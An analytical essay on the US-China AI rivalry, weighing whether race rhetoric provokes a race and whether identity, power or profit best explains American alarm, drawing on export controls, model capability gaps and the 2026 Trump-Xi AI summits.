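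There is less evidence that the talk itself provokes a response. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) argues that an us-versus-them framing gives China an incentive to join the race. The researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes a plausible way for talk of a race to do harm even without new export controls.

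Much of what the loop is supposed to explain also began before talk of an AI race, though that talk may have sped it up. China's drive for self-reliance is decades older, and its 2017 plan already aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer itself dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. American restrictions are older too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* traces efforts to hold back Chinese science and technology to the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989.

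### Whether China is racing for the same thing

The description of a race to superintelligence has much less basis in China's actions. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI through scale would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

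Some evidence points the other way. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes the two countries as locked in a modern space race, with both governments treating leadership in AI as central to economic, military and global power. Chinese companies don't always share their government's caution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly pursuing superintelligence. A government could also leave its most important military goals out of a published plan, although a huge concentration of chips and power stations would be harder to hide.

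On balance, the 2026 evidence suggests that China is competing hard to build and use AI, but that its government has not committed to the race that many Americans describe. This supports the charge that the race is a fiction, and weakens the claim that talk of it has made it real. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the United States to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. If China was still not racing for superintelligence two years later, such talk had not yet produced that race. By then the two governments had also begun a dialogue on AI.

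Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues can accept this, because they are warning about a race that American policy could still provoke. In the broader competition over chips, models and markets, critics can reasonably claim only that race talk intensified an existing rivalry.

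## Whether identity, power or profit best explains the rivalry

Two other explanations compete with Campbell's account of why Americans treat China as a danger. The first is that officials correctly see China as dangerous because it has the laboratories, the army and the ambition to hurt American interests. The second is that companies profit from invoking China, since doing so can help them win contracts and fend off regulation. Much of the record fits all three explanations, so the useful cases are those where their predictions differ.

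If power drives the rivalry, American alarm should rise and fall with what Chinese AI can do, and a democratic China with the same laboratories and missiles would still worry the Pentagon. If profit drives it, the alarm should be loudest when a bill or contract is at stake, and companies should disagree about China whenever their business interests differ. If identity drives it, as Campbell's argument implies, Americans should fear technology in Chinese hands that they tolerate elsewhere. Campbell also makes a stronger claim, that a state cannot do without dangers. If that is right, a new danger should appear whenever an old one fades.

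### The case that the danger is real

When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China on October 7, 2022, its stated reason was that the Chinese armed forces were using supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. AI can also make surveillance cheaper for a government that already represses the Uyghurs. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

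These worries would matter less if Chinese models were years behind. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills and judged two Chinese models to be about as good as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models.

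In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. The power explanation predicts this pattern, in which policymakers grow more alarmed as the lead shrinks.

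The size of the AI gap between the US and China depends on the measure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. CAISI based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. A nine-month lead would still be short for a technology with military uses.

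### How civilian AI comes to look military

China could alarm the United States without meaning to. In a *security dilemma*, a step that one state takes for its own safety makes another feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. Kot's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, applies this to AI through *dual-use distinguishability*, meaning how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. A tank is plainly a weapon, but foreign officials can't tell from a satellite photograph whether a data centre is translating text or simulating warheads.

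Kot argues that how easily foreign officials can separate civilian from military uses depends on the country as well as the chips. It is harder when private companies have to serve the state's aims and when civilian and military industries are closely linked. From the 1990s, the United States approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. This policy worked only while American officials could tell the two apart. Kot says Xi's efforts to enlist much of Chinese society for national security made this harder, until American officials largely stopped judging buyers individually and restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country.

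This helps to explain a disagreement about the 2022 controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen insisted that the United States was trying to limit China's military, not its economy. One analyst thought the economic costs were "well out of proportion" to the military concerns Washington cited. Both claims could be true if American officials no longer knew how to limit China's military without also limiting its economy.

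Kot concentrates on how China looks from Washington, but the same reasoning applies to how America looks from Beijing. Transformer reports that Palantir won American defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. An official in Beijing might struggle to separate American AI companies from the Pentagon. Kot concedes that the contrast between an American free market and Chinese state capitalism may be a false dichotomy, and that a single case can't establish a general theory.

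Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, examines the Chinese side. ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind and about threats to its ideology and regime. The government regulated generative AI to keep order at home while trying to improve China's own models. DeepSeek's success then alarmed Americans, and the competition intensified. On this account, a company's product set off the first alarm without any need for American officials to talk of a race.

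However, the security dilemma that Zeng describes is partly about identity from the start, because it includes fear for the regime. A chatbot that answers political questions freely is a problem for the Communist Party because of what the party stands for, and would be one even if it had no military use. This is close to Connolly's idea about other ways of life.

### Why capabilities alone don't identify an enemy

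Constructivists reply that capabilities do not determine which states count as threats. Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threatened the United States less than five North Korean ones. By the same reasoning, whether a model that writes malicious code is an American national security problem depends on whose model people judge it to be.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't by itself establish Campbell's view. Realists such as Stephen Walt hold that states judge threats by another state's distance and apparent intentions as well as its strength. Britain is an American ally, whereas China claims Taiwan, on which the United States depends for its most advanced chips. An American planner can therefore treat the two countries differently for reasons unrelated to identity.

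Identity matters more when officials have to judge intentions, because they seldom have direct evidence of them. Kot calls the AI competition partly "a story of perception and misperception", which allows for causation in the opposite direction from the thesis. Officials who already think of China as hostile may be quicker to suspect Chinese companies of military ties.

The earlier American alarm about Japan is a rough comparison. It faded when Japan's growth stalled, much as the power explanation predicts. But Washington responded mainly with tariffs and trade agreements, and did not try to cut Japan off from advanced chips. Power may explain why Americans were alarmed in both cases, but not why they went so much further against China. Identity could explain the difference, and so could the fact that Japan hosted American bases and had no plans to fight the United States.

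### Who gains from the alarm

Companies have a simpler reason to talk about China, which is profit. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." When the administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times. According to Transformer, OpenAI invoked China in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

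Much of this effort has gone into resisting regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, apparently to court the Chinese government. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its chief executive warned against "uncoordinated state laws". OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political committee that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

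Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder also supported CSET and RAND, two of the organisations it credits with shaping Biden's policy on China.

Some of the promotion has been less open. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a *WIRED* report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Others suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Capelouto this was far-fetched. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, thought Chinese state media were more likely taking advantage of an argument that Americans had started.

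The profit explanation also fits the disagreements between companies well. Nvidia, which sells chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models and sells no chips, wants tighter controls. But profit doesn't explain why the government restricted the sales of one of the country's most valuable companies, or why an industry group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had to push back against stronger controls. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that they were slowing AI development. Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, so he was making the same argument even as he did something that probably cost his company money.

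Paid influencers are a problem for Campbell's argument because he denied that an actor with settled aims is behind a discourse of danger. A company that pays for a video about China presumably knows what it wants the video to achieve. Campbell could answer that the video works only on people who already have an idea of America that China seems to offend, and that a similar warning about Norway winning the AI race would fail.

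I think this answer rescues only part of his position.

 

On this account, identity explains why an appeal to stay ahead of China might succeed, and profit explains why somebody makes it during the debate over a particular bill. The account assumes that the appeal works, but a similar one barely changed people's responses in GovAI's survey experiment. If the appeal does work, people may be responding to China's powerful AI models rather than to its political identity. Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning about the same capability, and varying only which country has it and whether that country is a democracy.

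### The September summit as a test

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in September 2026. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications but made no major breakthroughs.

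The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use this term for AI. Trump prefers it because he dislikes the word "AI". The Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers instead to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The name is therefore no evidence that either government is racing to build superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability.

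Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Around the end of October, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Tao's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

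Six days later, the Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may have influenced the timing. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that same week, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them holding hands and briefly hugging. The two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which went beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons.

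By early December the chip dispute was no closer to a settlement. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, while *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese entities, including the military, at $10 billion. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, in Miami.

Power most easily explains why rivals cooperate to avoid disaster while continuing to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but kept building missiles. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid an AI catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. Profit explains this less well. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called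 for secure channels between governments and infrastructure operators, but Nvidia had little to gain from new limits on its customers.

Cooperation doesn't refute Campbell's claim that states need dangers, because he never said the danger had to be China. It may have shifted from China to AI itself, since the summit came during a month of alarm about the technology. One Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety, and another had estimated a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade.

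If it had moved completely, the community in danger would have been humanity, and officials would have had less reason to contrast Americans with Chinese. But Bessent added a danger that the two countries shared to the one that divided them. In the interview in which he praised the agreement on military AI, he also called America's technological lead the best defence against Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

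### What would count against Campbell

Saying that the danger has moved makes Campbell's stronger thesis very hard to refute. If hostility confirms the thesis and cooperation shows only that officials have found another danger, no summit could count against it. His broad sense of foreign policy makes the thesis even harder to refute, because people in every country treat somebody or something as foreign.

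A defender could reply that a constitutive claim isn't meant to predict events, just as the rules of chess fit every legal game but aren't meant to predict the winner. This is a good defence of Campbell's way of reading texts, but a thesis that fits both an agreement in September and new chip restrictions in November can't explain why either happened when it did.

The weaker thesis, that American leaders often turn difference into danger and define their country by doing so, is easier to test. Researchers could compare official speeches about AI in medicine or schools with speeches about AI and China. If officials described America in the same terms in both, the contrast with China would add little to how they define the country. Trump's second administration is a difficult case for the thesis, since it largely dropped the contrast between democracy and autocracy but kept competing with China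 over AI.

To test the stronger thesis, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a danger and how long a state could go without one. Suppose the dialogue lasted ten years, Washington lifted its chip controls and American officials stopped describing China as a threat. If no other enemy at home or abroad took China's place, and Americans still had a recognisable idea of their country, Campbell would be wrong. If officials instead grew more alarmed about something else that had not become more dangerous, he would have much better evidence than he has now.

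The gap between Chinese and American models may offer a quicker test. If China falls further behind, as Ahmed warns, the power explanation predicts that American alarm will ease. If the alarm doesn't ease, identity and profit become more plausible explanations, and researchers could check whether American warnings about China follow the timing of bills and contracts.
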